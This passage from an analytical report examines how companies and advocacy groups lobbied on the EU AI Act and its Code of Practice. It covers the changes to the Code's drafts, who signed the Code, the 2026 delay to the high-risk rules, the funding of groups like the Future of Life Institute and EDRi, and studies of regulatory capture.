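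There was a legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a small, cheap model can discriminate as badly as a large one. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the experts had twice included discrimination while working from it. They apparently changed their minds between December and March, when Google, Microsoft and others were lobbying hard. The US government's letter against the Code, which the press reported in late April, came too late to explain the change, although Vice President JD Vance had attacked EU rules at a summit in Paris in February. Company influence is therefore likely, but the evidence is weaker than for outside testing because it doesn't include an explanation from the drafters.

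Legal objections from large companies did not always succeed. In April, Microsoft asked the experts to make manipulation optional too, arguing that it depended on how a product used the model and that the Act already banned manipulative systems, but it stayed on the compulsory list.

The change on discrimination affects cases like the earlier example of a hiring tool that marks down women who have taken career breaks. Under the Code, the laboratory that built the underlying model no longer automatically has to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, so more of the work of addressing it falls to the software firm that sells the tool. The large model builders had wanted this division of labour since 2022.

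Corporate Europe Observatory is less convincing when it says that the second draft introduced a weaker category of additional risks. The word "may" in the first draft already allowed companies to look for other systemic risks, such as large-scale violations of privacy. The second draft committed them to considering such risks, which was slightly stricter. CAIDP, a US-based digital-policy group, wanted the drafters to go further and list large-scale violations of fundamental rights among the systemic risks.

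A participant from a non-profit told the investigators that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The second draft asked companies to check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. Google wanted the code to require only "reasonable efforts" to make these checks. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* called for deleting two of the copyright measures because they would make companies prove that they had complied.

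The third draft called only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about such datasets, and used the same phrase for preventing models from reproducing protected works. The phrase is so common in legal writing that the match with Google's wording does not show that Google was the source, but the result was close to Google's request and fell short of Microsoft's. The European Writers' Council still objected that authors had to prove that a company had used their books, usually with no way to find out.

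### Who signed and who refused

Companies could influence the Code partly because the Commission wanted them to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist said during the drafting that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. An anonymous participant from civil society told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters would give them "enough to get them to sign".

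Nemitz and Oueslati thought that the Commission had more leverage than it was using. It could give the Code general validity without any company's signature, and companies that refused to sign would still have to obey the AI Act. They argued that officials had turned a refusal to sign into a bargaining tool by treating the number of signatures as a measure of success. When the Code was finished, Virkkunen urged companies to join, saying "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs", quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. She was promoting the Code, but the remark shows why critics worried that companies' needs had come first.

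Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and must show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Major Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

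Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google and Microsoft had said much the same about earlier drafts, but both signed. Microsoft's president had told reporters in July that the company would probably sign, according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025).

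*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies that signed the Code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The signatories also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code consistently. This gives them regular access to their regulator while it works out what the rules mean in practice.

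Business groups gave the Code a mixed reception. In spring 2025, twelve European digital associations called the third draft "encouraging" but insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Bitkom (2025) found the final version simpler than the first drafts and closer to the wording of the law, but still complained of vague testing duties and too much bureaucracy.

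### The campaign for a pause

A week before the Code appeared, more than 45 business leaders asked the Commission for a two-year "clock stop" on the AI Act. In a letter of 3 July 2025, they warned that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" threatened Europe's competitiveness. They wanted to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, due to apply from August 2025, and those on high-risk systems, due a year later. Dozens of start-ups, including Synthesia and Lovable, had called for a pause a few days earlier, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025).

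The business leaders belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of 60 European companies that the US investment firm General Catalyst had brought together. They included the founders of the AI start-ups Mistral and Black Forest Labs, along with leaders of larger companies such as Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and Lufthansa. Like many signatories of the June 2023 open letter, many of them ran companies that would mainly buy AI models rather than build them.

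Some of their complaints were specific. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French software company, told Sifted that Mirakl was comfortable with 90% of the Act. But he said that nobody could define a substantial modification of an AI system, even though a firm that made one could take on the heavier duties of a provider. He also feared that 27 national regulators would interpret the Act differently. A pause would give officials time to fix such problems, but it would also postpone protections in the parts of the law that were already clear.

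Mistral signed the Code within a month of asking for the pause, and Mensch had called the Act workable in March. This suggests that Mistral could operate under the rules, though a company can sensibly ask for a delay while preparing to comply.

The Commission ruled out a pause within days of the letter, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed pausing the rules for high-risk systems as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. Frankfurt School's *Anhang zum Positionspapier* (2026) notes that the Commission took comments on the package until March 2026. Parliament and the Council approved the AI part in June 2026, weeks before the high-risk duties were to take effect.

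| Duties | Original date | Date after the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI that serves as a safety component in products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The business leaders got 16 of the 24 months of delay they wanted for high-risk uses, but none for general-purpose models. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), legislators also went against industry by halving the extra time for providers to start marking AI-generated content, from six months to three, and by adding a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

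### Unfinished standards and who writes them

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and use suitable data, for example, but does not specify exactly how to test for bias. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rule. Without standards, companies would have to work out the details alone and hope that regulators agreed.

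The availability of the standards and the Code explains the pattern of delays fairly well. The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the standards they depended on were late. It could leave the dates for model builders unchanged because they had the Code to follow until standards for their own duties arrived. datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)* expects those standards from August 2027. The Commission initially tied the new high-risk dates to the completion of the standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Legislators then fixed those two dates in the law.

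But company employees help to write the standards, which are therefore not a cause entirely separate from the companies. The European committees CEN and CENELEC run a joint group on AI, to which national standards bodies send experts. Corporate Europe Observatory found that a little over half of the group's members worked for companies or consultancies. *Intellectual property for all*, a text from the German authors' rights campaign urheber.info, quotes a complaint that corporations are writing "rules that will govern their own AI products" and that independent experts and civil society are "out-numbered, under-funded".

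Companies have legitimate reasons to sit on the committee, since a test is useless if no factory or software firm can run it. They can also pay employees to attend years of meetings, which few campaign groups can afford. But a seat doesn't guarantee a company the outcome it wants, and the corporate members don't all have the same interests, since some build models and others buy them.

The published evidence does not show that company experts slowed the work to win a delay. Some firms had a motive to do so, but others, like Mirakl, mainly wanted certainty. The committee also had a large and unfamiliar subject to cover in a short time. Minutes and successive drafts would help settle the matter, but standards committees work largely in private.

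### Other causes of the delay

The US government also pressed for a delay. In April 2025, its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter that attacked the Code and, according to press reports cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, urged a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Trump administration had already threatened tariffs over European fines and taxes on American technology companies. This may have made the Commission more eager to look flexible. But the rules for general-purpose models, which mattered most to the largest US developers, took effect on time.

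The Commission also had its own political reasons. In late 2024 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to reduce the regulatory burden on business. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) describes around a dozen packages that the Commission proposed from February 2025 onward to simplify EU law in fields including defence, energy, chemicals and agriculture. AI companies cannot have caused all of this, although business groups in many industries had pushed for simplification. The Commission would probably have looked for something to relax in the AI Act even without a campaign aimed specifically at the Act.

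Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) attribute much more influence to the companies. In an article-by-article analysis of the whole Digital Omnibus package, including its changes to privacy law, they argue that the Commission adopted key messages from large technology companies. This kind of analysis can't separate the companies' influence from the effects of late standards or the Commission's own plans. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, a collection of replies to the allegations, records no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft. CCIA, a technology trade association, declined to comment.

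Late standards made some delay reasonable, but they do not explain why legislators also used the law of June 2026 to exempt products covered by the EU's machinery rules from the direct application of the AI Act. The law left the Commission to add AI requirements under the machinery rules instead. Pressure from manufacturers is a plausible explanation, and so is a wish to avoid subjecting the same product to two overlapping sets of rules. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to see the manufacturers' requests and the negotiators' reasons for accepting them.

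Microsoft also kept lobbying while the law was under negotiation. It sent Germany's digital ministry papers on the AI Act in October 2025 and twice in March 2026, and also sent the last one to members of the German parliament.

Many businesses still disliked the result. Stan reports that companies and trade bodies in several industries told Politico the EU's simplification drive was too slow, costly and complicated, and that an official at BusinessEurope said it was "drowning in the inertia" of technical talks. Digital rights groups thought it went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said the EU had only given itself more time.

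Companies may have gained a good deal and still be dissatisfied, since they have an incentive to keep asking for more. The delay came so late that firms that had prepared for August 2026 gained less from it than firms that had waited. By December 2026 the Commission could fine the makers of general-purpose models, and the new deadline for marking AI-generated content had just passed. A company selling software that ranks job applicants had another year before the Act's high-risk rules applied.

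## Lobbying by advocacy groups

Campaign groups lobbied on the AI Act much as companies did, by drafting legal wording, meeting officials, briefing parliamentary staff and writing articles. They got much of what they asked for on general-purpose AI, but showing that their lobbying caused this is as hard as it is for most of the companies' gains. EU rules let them disclose less about their lobbying costs than companies must.

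The groups fall roughly into two camps. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a small US non-profit that works on AI governance, worry most about catastrophes that very powerful AI might cause. The other camp worries more about people's rights and the power of large companies. It includes European Digital Rights (EDRi), its member Access Now, Corporate Europe Observatory and the AI Now Institute, an American research group.

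### Where the money comes from

Elon Musk paid for the Future of Life Institute's first research grants soon after it began in 2014. The institute became far richer in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by a conservative American research group, puts the gift at $665.8 million. Selling a lot of a cryptocurrency can make its price collapse, so the institute may have received less. The institute's *Finances* page describes the gift as unconditional and part of it as an endowment.

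The Future of Life Institute spent $16.3 million in 2023, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*, and $17.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's collection of its tax filings, *Future Of Life Institute*. In 2025 its spending rose to $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities.

The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that it received $45.2 million, 99% of its 2025 revenue, from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. Lightcone probably holds money from Buterin's gift, since the institute had only $5.7 million in assets at the end of the year. The institute's finances page doesn't mention Lightcone.

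The Future Society had a budget of just under €2 million in 2023, according to LobbyFacts' copy of its entry in the Transparency Register. Five donors provided nearly all of the budget, including the Future of Life Institute, which gave €365,000, or 18%.

EDRi is a network of more than 60 organisations. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 20 staff in Brussels, seven of them working on policy. EDRi's donors in 2025 included the Ford Foundation, Luminate and Open Society Foundations, according to its *Funding*. Companies such as Mozilla, DuckDuckGo and NordVPN also donated, but EDRi caps corporate donations at 30% of its budget. Corporate Europe Observatory takes no money from companies, governments or the EU, according to LobbyFacts, a database it runs with LobbyControl.

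| Organisation | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $46.2 million (2025) | All spending worldwide |
| The Future Society | €2 million (2023) | Whole budget |
| EDRi | €300,000 to €399,999 (2020) | EU lobbying |
| Corporate Europe Observatory | €100,000 to €199,999 (2020) | EU lobbying |
| Meta | Over €10 million (2025) | EU lobbying |

The figures for EDRi and Corporate Europe Observatory come from their old register entries, in LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)* and *Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*. These entries are old because groups that declare no commercial interests have not had to estimate their lobbying costs since September 2021. The figure for Meta comes from Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

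### The Future of Life Institute and Meta

The institute spent the equivalent of about €39 million on all its work worldwide in 2025, nearly four times what Meta declared for EU lobbying alone. Transparency International EU, which runs the *Integrity Watch EU* database of registered lobbyists, warns that comparing an organisation's total spending with another's lobbying spending is "factually misleading".

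The Future of Life Institute paid its staff of more than 35 people in the United States and Europe about €4.3 million in 2025. Even if they had all worked only on EU lobbying, their pay would have been less than half of Meta's declared lobbying budget. The institute also spent about €10 million on contractors, professional fees and publicity, but some of its largest campaigns were outside the EU. The institute's *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026) announces six- to seven-figure spending in each of several American states.

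The gap was also wide while the EU was negotiating the Act. The institute's Brussels team had three people in late 2022, according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico article. Social Europe reported that Google held 15 passes to the European Parliament in 2023.

The institute's German declaration deserves the same suspicion as a doubtful company entry. Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) names three people who lobby for the institute and describes events and direct meetings with members of the German parliament. Yet the institute declared €0 in lobbying costs and no staff time for 2025. In June of that year, it recorded in the same register its request for compulsory independent testing under the Code of Practice. It may have done most of that work in Brussels and spent very little time on it in Germany. But campaigners would rightly have complained if Google had named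 three lobbyists and declared no costs.

The Future Society met with commissioners' personal staff despite having a small budget and only four part-time lobbyists, together equal to two full-time posts. LobbyFacts lists seven meetings, although two entries appear to record the same video call. Five of the meetings were about the AI Act or how to apply it, and three of those took place between 6 October and 30 November 2023, when governments were arguing over foundation models.

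### What the two camps wanted

The Future of Life Institute opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, soon after the Commission proposed the Act. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, the institute published *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, whose first topic was general-purpose AI.

Two months later, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed draft articles for the law. Developers of general-purpose systems would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse and register their systems. An outside body would check each system before it went on sale.

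The paper mainly argued that a flaw in one general system can spread to every product built on it. For example, researchers had found a bias against Muslims in one such system, and the institute warned that this bias could reappear in chatbots or teaching materials. European firms that built on these systems, most of which were American, could not fully understand the risks.

Rights groups also wanted the EU AI Act to cover general-purpose AI (GPAI). In April 2023, weeks after the pause letter, researchers from the AI Now Institute and other organisations published *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, a brief with more than 50 signatories. It argues that regulation "at the application layer" alone cannot deal with the risks of general models, so the law must hold developers responsible for their data and design choices. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that investigates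 automated decisions, backed the brief.

Both camps also opposed the Council's clause letting developers avoid their duties by ruling out high-risk uses in a disclaimer. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, objected that this opt-out would help large companies avoid responsibility and leave small firms with the burden. OpenAI had opposed the clause because it wanted a wider opt-out.

People from the two camps sometimes worked together. In May 2022 Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties co-wrote an article calling for the law to treat developers as providers, as Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's op-ed on GPAI* (2022) notes. They could agree on this without agreeing on which danger mattered most, because a developer can test a model both for discrimination and for help with making weapons before releasing it, while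 most of its customers can't test properly for either.

The camps differed more over how to test models. Brakel and Uuk wanted accredited auditors to test models for dangerous capabilities, unethical behaviour and other risks, and to certify them before release. The AI Now brief warned that narrow tests could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" and wanted civil society and independent researchers to help decide how to examine models. Certification gives companies a clear standard to meet. Involving more groups is slower, but it makes sense if researchers cannot yet measure the harms that matter.

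The advocacy groups also ranked the harms differently. Brakel and Uuk discussed bias and false information, but they wanted the law to cover systems that could act in the world, make dangerous chemicals or plan over long periods. The AI Now brief emphasised harms that general models had already caused. The rights camp also worried more about the companies themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the AI Now Institute's conclusion that "There is no AI without Big Tech", because so few companies control the resources that advanced models need.

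The advocacy groups disagreed most sharply about the pause. The Future of Life Institute had asked for it. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead the AI Now brief, had co-written a paper that the pause letter cited, and the citation had angered Emily Bender. Critics like Bender thought a pause did not address who controlled the technology.

### How their requests fared

| Request | Who made it | Adopted Act |
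|---|---|---|
| Duties on those who build general models | Both camps | Met, with heavier duties for the most powerful |
| No opt-out for builders that rule out high-risk uses | Both camps | Mostly met |
| Outside assessment before release | Future of Life Institute | Not met |
| Checks on what customers do with a model | Future of Life Institute | Not met |
| An independent EU body for AI | Future of Life Institute | Partly met, by an office inside the Commission |
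| A ban on manipulation that goes beyond subliminal methods | Future of Life Institute | Mostly met |

As with the companies, how well the advocacy groups did depends on the starting point for comparison. The result is good for them compared with the Commission's 2021 proposal, but weaker than Parliament's June 2023 position.

Companies did not oppose all of the campaigners' requests. Brakel and Uuk wanted customer checks that would have required a model's builder to find out how customers used it and restrict access if they were causing a risk. They pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already supported versions of these checks. Even with that support, the checks did not get into the law.

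The institute's strongest claim to influence concerns France's May 2022 draft, which extended duties to general-purpose systems. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced this under the heading "France backs major FLI position" and noted that the institute had asked for the change since 2021. The French draft required accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and risk management, and the institute's own draft gave priority to the first three.

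That match is suggestive, but the Commission's proposal already listed the same requirements for high-risk systems, so two people looking for a minimum set could easily choose the same ones. Others were asking for similar things. The Dutch organisation ALLAI had argued for including general-purpose AI, and Axel Voss had suggested a version of the institute's definition in a draft opinion for Parliament. Many governments had also commented on the earlier Slovenian text. According to the institute's paper, the French presidency was already considering moving the article on general-purpose systems, so France was working on the subject before the paper appeared.

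This detail also shows that the institute knew something about the Council's unfinished work. Corporate Europe Observatory treated similar knowledge as proof that Microsoft had inside information, but the knowledge does not show influence in either case.

The institute had a good reputation among people involved in the negotiations. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, called its staff "rather pragmatic" and said they had legal and technical expertise, NEWS.am reports. The same article says Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, was pushing for a broader ban on manipulative AI, as the institute wanted. He may have had his own reasons for doing so.

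The institute may have had real influence in early 2022, when general-purpose AI was still obscure and a small group with prepared wording could stand out. By 2023 its contribution is much harder to isolate because, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024), ChatGPT's popularity had surprised EU legislators.

### Did a few donors buy too much influence?

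Critics of the catastrophic-risk camp say that a few rich people have turned their own worries into public policy by funding experts, staff and whole organisations. NEWS.am reports concern about the Future of Life Institute's ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophe. Some feared that unlikely threats would distract lawmakers from more pressing problems.

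The grants partly support this criticism. The Future Society and the Future of Life Institute could approach the same official separately, although one was paying almost a fifth of the other's budget. An official who heard similar advice from both might overestimate how many people agreed with it. In Washington, the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. It had also given the Future of Life Institute modest grants, the latest for $176,000 in 2020, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute*.

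Governments need people who understand AI and struggle to hire them, which is how supporters defend such fellowships. But companies use the same argument to defend their own expert advice, and a donor who chooses which experts to fund can influence which risks officials hear about.

The Future of Life Institute replies that Buterin has no role in its decisions and that its own staff set its positions under a board of five directors. One director, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has donated to the institute, which says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. The institute refuses money from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic. But Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so refusing corporate donations does not remove every tie to the industry.

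An unconditional gift protects the institute from its donor, because Buterin cannot threaten to stop paying. But it also lets the institute spend very large sums without persuading members or new donors that it is right. EDRi has a stronger check of this kind, since its member organisations vote on its strategy. They adopted the current strategy in May 2025, after 75% of members and affiliates commented on drafts.

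Wealthy donors also support the rights groups. Luminate and Open Society Foundations get their money from the billionaires Pierre Omidyar and George Soros, respectively. Mozilla and DuckDuckGo compete with Google, so they could gain from rules that weaken it. EDRi says that accepting a donation does not mean endorsing the donor, and it limits any one corporate gift to 7.5% of its previous year's income. This limit reduces the risk that a single company could control EDRi, but foundations may still favour groups that already agree with them.

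Donors may have helped to put catastrophic risk on the agenda in Washington, but they did not always prevail and could not keep companies from pushing back. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a Politico article, describes American lawmakers becoming more sceptical about catastrophic risk after months of talks with IBM and its allies. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired a House group on AI, called licensing the most advanced models "the wrong path".

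*Influence of NGOs on the European legislative process* (2025), a study by the right-wing Patriots for Europe Foundation, argues that there is "little or no documentation" of lobbying by NGOs. The foundation belongs to a party that is hostile to many of these groups, and the study does not concern AI, but it has a point about the records, because people requesting documents on the AI Act were mainly looking for company papers. Campaign groups usually publish their position papers, so their policy requests are easier to trace than those in private company papers, but outsiders know little about what the groups said in meetings.

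Some of the same politicians objected to EU grants for environmental groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) dismisses that dispute as a "non-story". It has little bearing on the AI Act, because neither the Future of Life Institute nor Corporate Europe Observatory accepts government money, and EDRi's published list of donors for 2025 includes no EU institution.

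### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

The two camps have since focused on different issues. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be built safely and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the American right-wing strategist Steve Bannon.

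This went much further than the pause letter, since the institute had asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and now wanted a ban with no end date. The ban was also narrower, because a company could keep improving ordinary models for some time without building superintelligence. As with the letter, a long list of signatures is evidence of public concern but doesn't show any effect on governments.

PauseAI, a separate campaign group, organised a demonstration in Brussels in February 2026 for a global pause on developing the most advanced AI. It held a training weekend for volunteers beforehand, with a speech by Stuart Russell, one of the experts consulted on the pause letter.

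EDRi spent much of this period opposing the Digital Omnibus. It joined more than 500 groups in a campaign against weakening EU laws on labour, the environment and digital rights, and gathered over 100 delegates in October 2025 to plan a common strategy. Campaigners put up billboards across Brussels on 19 November, the day the Commission proposed the package. On 23 June 2026, between Parliament's and the Council's votes on the AI part of the package, a summit in Brussels launched a list of demands for digital policy (EDRi, 2026).

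The coalition did not stop the delay to the high-risk rules. It may have helped prevent deeper cuts, but the timing of a billboard campaign is not enough to show that it did.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in 2026, combines concerns from both camps. It rejects AI monopolies and exemptions from oversight, as the rights camp often does. It also says that AI must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", a concern closer to the Future of Life Institute's.

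### Checking evidence from campaigners

Corporate Europe Observatory supplies much of the evidence on company lobbying and also campaigns to restrict that lobbying. On the web page for Schyns's report, the group asks readers to sign a petition for more open trilogues. Bram Vranken, a researcher and campaigner for the group, used the group's meeting counts in his Social Europe article to argue that the EU should restrict lobbying by large technology companies, as it did with tobacco companies.

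Campaigners' counts of lobbying activity can be accurate, and readers can check many of them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a guide for journalists, explains that the register lists declared costs, lobbyists, topics and some Commission meetings. LobbyFacts has copied the register every day since 2012, so readers can compare a company's current declaration with its older ones. Its software is open source, according to its description page. However, totals can include errors such as the duplicate call in The Future Society's entry, so it is worth reading the individual records before using a total.

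Like Corporate Europe Observatory, Transparency International EU campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, but it collects and analyses the official records separately. It found that 84 of the 100 organisations with the most access to the current Commission represent corporate interests. NGOs make up 27% of the register but took part in only 16% of the meetings. These figures support Corporate Europe Observatory's general claim that business has better access, although they cover all subjects and a later period than the AI Act negotiations.

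The best way to check claims about what companies wanted is to read the companies' own papers. Google's October 2023 paper, for example, shows that Corporate Europe Observatory misreported which tier of models Google wanted to drop. Claims about what the lobbying caused need more evidence. The page for Schyns's report says that the industry's "lobby blitz generated the desired results" because Parliament and the Council had put off the question of general-purpose AI. The Council's text confirms that the Council left the details for later, but it would take evidence from the negotiators to show whether the lobbying was the reason.

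## Expert interviews, coded news reports and the charge of regulatory capture

Critics of the AI industry often say it has captured its regulators, and some people inside the industry say the same about their competitors. Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Researchers have looked for signs of it in interviews, news reports and the wording of EU rules. Influence is hard to prove, and capture is even harder to prove. Their work helps describe how companies try to influence AI policy, but it does not establish that they captured the AI Act.

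### Influence and harm

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare above public welfare. Under this definition, companies must have influenced the policy, and the result must be contrary to the public interest. This excludes bad rules that officials write without any help from companies, which are ordinary policy failures, and good rules that companies persuade officials to adopt.

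This definition does not depend on a company's motives, so a company could capture a regulator while sincerely believing in the rule it wanted. A rule could also turn out to be good even if the company campaigned for it cynically.

The idea of regulatory capture is usually traced to the economist George Stigler, who wrote about it in 1971. In the classic version, established companies support strict requirements, such as licences, because these keep new competitors out. Later researchers widened the term to include companies that get rules weakened or removed. An accusation of capture may therefore mean that a company sought stricter rules or that it sought weaker ones.

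*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that industries like AI are especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for help, often from experts who work for the companies concerned. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it is not evidence that any particular rule resulted from capture.

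The Code of Practice shows why the harm is harder to establish than the influence. When the drafters made outside testing conditional in December 2024, they cited the objections of model providers, which is strong evidence that companies influenced the text. But the weaker rule may not have been worse for the public. A strict duty might have delayed useful products in return for poor tests if few outsiders were qualified to test advanced models, though even a mediocre test might have been worth the delay if a model could help someone make a weapon. Better data could narrow the disagreement about those effects, but someone would still have to judge how much delay a given amount of safety is worth, which evidence about lobbying cannot settle.

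Wei and colleagues asked experts which goals AI regulation should serve and got 14 different answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Some of the goals, such as innovation and the protection of rights, can conflict, so one expert may see a law as a sensible compromise while another sees it as the result of regulatory capture.

The judgement also requires comparing the rule with the law that legislators would have adopted without the lobbying, which nobody can observe. Earlier drafts are a poor substitute, since the AI Act looks strict next to some and weak next to others.

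### Seventeen interviews about American policy

Wei and colleagues studied US policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024, shortly after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people from six American civil society organisations, mostly think tanks. Three other interviews were with staff of think tanks in the EU, and one was with a British policy expert. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

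| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Publishing a voluntary safety policy that becomes the starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
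| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

The counts show how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The interviewer also showed interviewees a prepared list of channels and asked which mattered most, so some may have named channels they would not have thought of themselves. Most interviewees worked in research or at think tanks, which may help explain why academic capture ranked third.

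Some answers also repeated evidence already public. One interviewee said that industry had 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023. This is almost exactly Corporate Europe Observatory's figure, and Wei and colleagues cite the group for it. Two people separately brought up Cédric O's move from the French government to Mistral, which the press had already reported. These answers are evidence of what experts considered important, but they don't independently confirm the campaigners' findings.

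Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy, although many worried about how much influence they had. A majority feared capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One argued that AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully enough to want such protection, an argument that has weakened as developers have found more paying customers. The other said the idea of building barriers "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs, which most rivals cannot afford anyway.

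Wei and colleagues warn that their results may not hold outside the United States. Only four of the interviews were with people based in Europe, too few to support separate European figures. Some channels of influence also work differently there. In four interviews, people named donations and gifts as important, but the Commission officials who draft EU laws have no election campaigns to fund. European interviewees described lobbyists appealing to national interests to get easier rules for local companies, which fits what Mistral and Aleph Alpha did in 2023.

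The finding on agenda-setting applies better to the EU. Interviewees said that companies wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI had made the same case to the European Commission.

One European interviewee said the industry had tried to weaken the AI Act by broadening its open-source exemption and raising the computing threshold for the most advanced models. The adopted Act kept an open-source exemption, but negotiators lowered the threshold.

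### Coding 100 news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, list 27 mechanisms of capture and report 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials taking jobs in the industry;
- market influence, such as organising small firms to oppose a law;
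- elusion of law, which includes ignoring laws and misinterpreting them;
- influence on knowledge and public debate, which includes hype, funding research and governments adopting the industry's framing.

Seven experts met weekly for ten months and collected 100 reports about AI regulation that they considered credible, and the team drew 25 of its articles at random from these. To find the other 75, it searched Google News for articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which covered the AI Act trilogues and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. From the 24,629 results, the team kept only Reuters articles, because an earlier study had rated Reuters highly for reliability, and then only those with a title containing a term such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "AI Act". It then checked the titles for relevance, which left 181 articles, and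 sampled 75 of them.

Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one coder had treated Mistral's partnership with the German defence company Helsing as economic coercion of the government, until the team limited that category to explicit threats. Discussion can correct such mistakes, but because the coders talked until they agreed, their initial agreement is a better measure of how clear the categories were.

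The largest category was influence on knowledge and public debate, which appeared in 55 articles, followed by elusion of law. In 49 articles, the coders also found a narrative that justified capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), appeals to the national interest, and appeals to competitiveness.

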